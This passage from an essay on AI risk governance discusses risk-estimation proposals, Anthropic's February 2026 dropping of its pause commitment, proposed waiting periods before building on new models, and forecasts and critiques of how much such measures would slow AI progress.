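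However, ability is only one part of risk. Murray and colleagues of the research group SaferAI object that company frameworks ignore factors such as how many attackers there are and whom they target. They propose estimating how often people would attempt a given attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do, then comparing the result with a limit on risk. That would measure the right thing, but there is little data, so many of the inputs have to come from experts. A trigger based on these estimates would again depend on opinion, though on narrower questions that experts can more easily check.

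Measuring models' abilities also proved harder than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than answering questions. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It began using the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, but found that it couldn't make a strong case for others to do the same while it was uncertain about the risk itself.

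### The pause that Anthropic gave up

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the old policy had a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds nonbinding public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

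Anthropic's main argument for the change was that less careful companies would take the lead if it paused while others carried on. It also doubted that a single company could meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models against theft by the most capable governments. It did not justify the change by saying that the danger had fallen.

Williams and Freund note that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The commitment also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could force the company to stop. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think it better for a company to be honest than to maintain a promise it would not follow.

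They still see a loss. A pause would have hurt Anthropic, and so would have shown other companies and governments that it took the danger seriously. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why it is proceeding anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Anthropic could also have tried to make its promise more openly conditional on others' actions, which is roughly what the new version does.

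The thresholds have moved too. One of the old ones was a model that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. The February version replaced it with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions. Some of these revisions may be minor, but a trigger can't protect a decision from changing opinions if the company can rewrite the trigger just as easily. Laws and outside auditors would make the trigger harder to rewrite.

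### Waiting periods and late evidence

Nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules that would bind the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes stopping AI development, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. He recommends a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on speed. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

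He also wants companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Unlike an if-then commitment, the wait would apply even if nobody had found anything wrong. Regulators would have to decide which models count as much more capable, but not agree on how dangerous those models are. A government agency could lengthen the wait as evidence came in.

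Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it has helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems. If so, the delay improved security without the company first having to settle how large the risk was.

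These measures would gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) and Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*) estimated their effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Measure | Lifland: delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
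|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only a little worse. The two sets of figures agree closely, but they come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

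Lifland and his colleague Alek Westover would prefer limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that let a company proceed until auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the driver cannot even see the edge. He describes a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says that the driver should stop instead of slowing down.

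As with the Thames defences, work on AI safeguards has to start before the danger arrives, but AI changes much faster than the sea. Suppose safeguards take six months to install and a dangerous ability doubles every four months. The ability will grow by a factor of 2.8 during the work, so the trigger must be set at about a third of the dangerous level. If AI starts to speed up its own development and the doubling time falls to two months, the ability will grow eightfold, and the trigger must be set at an eighth of that level. Setting either trigger requires knowing the dangerous level in advance, and Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that it is difficult to recognise even after it has been reached.

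Westover adds that a company that promises to stop later is hard to believe, and that a sudden halt would leave governments little time to coordinate. He wants limits to start now, while researchers develop better ways to measure the risk. But he concedes that demanding proof of safety could hold AI back for too long, delaying its benefits or letting an adversary get ahead, and an early limit on computing power could do the same. Astronomers can accept 99 harmless notifications for every real impact because each one causes little disruption. Halting AI research for six months is far more disruptive, so the case for a very early trigger is strongest for measures that disrupt little and are easy to reverse.
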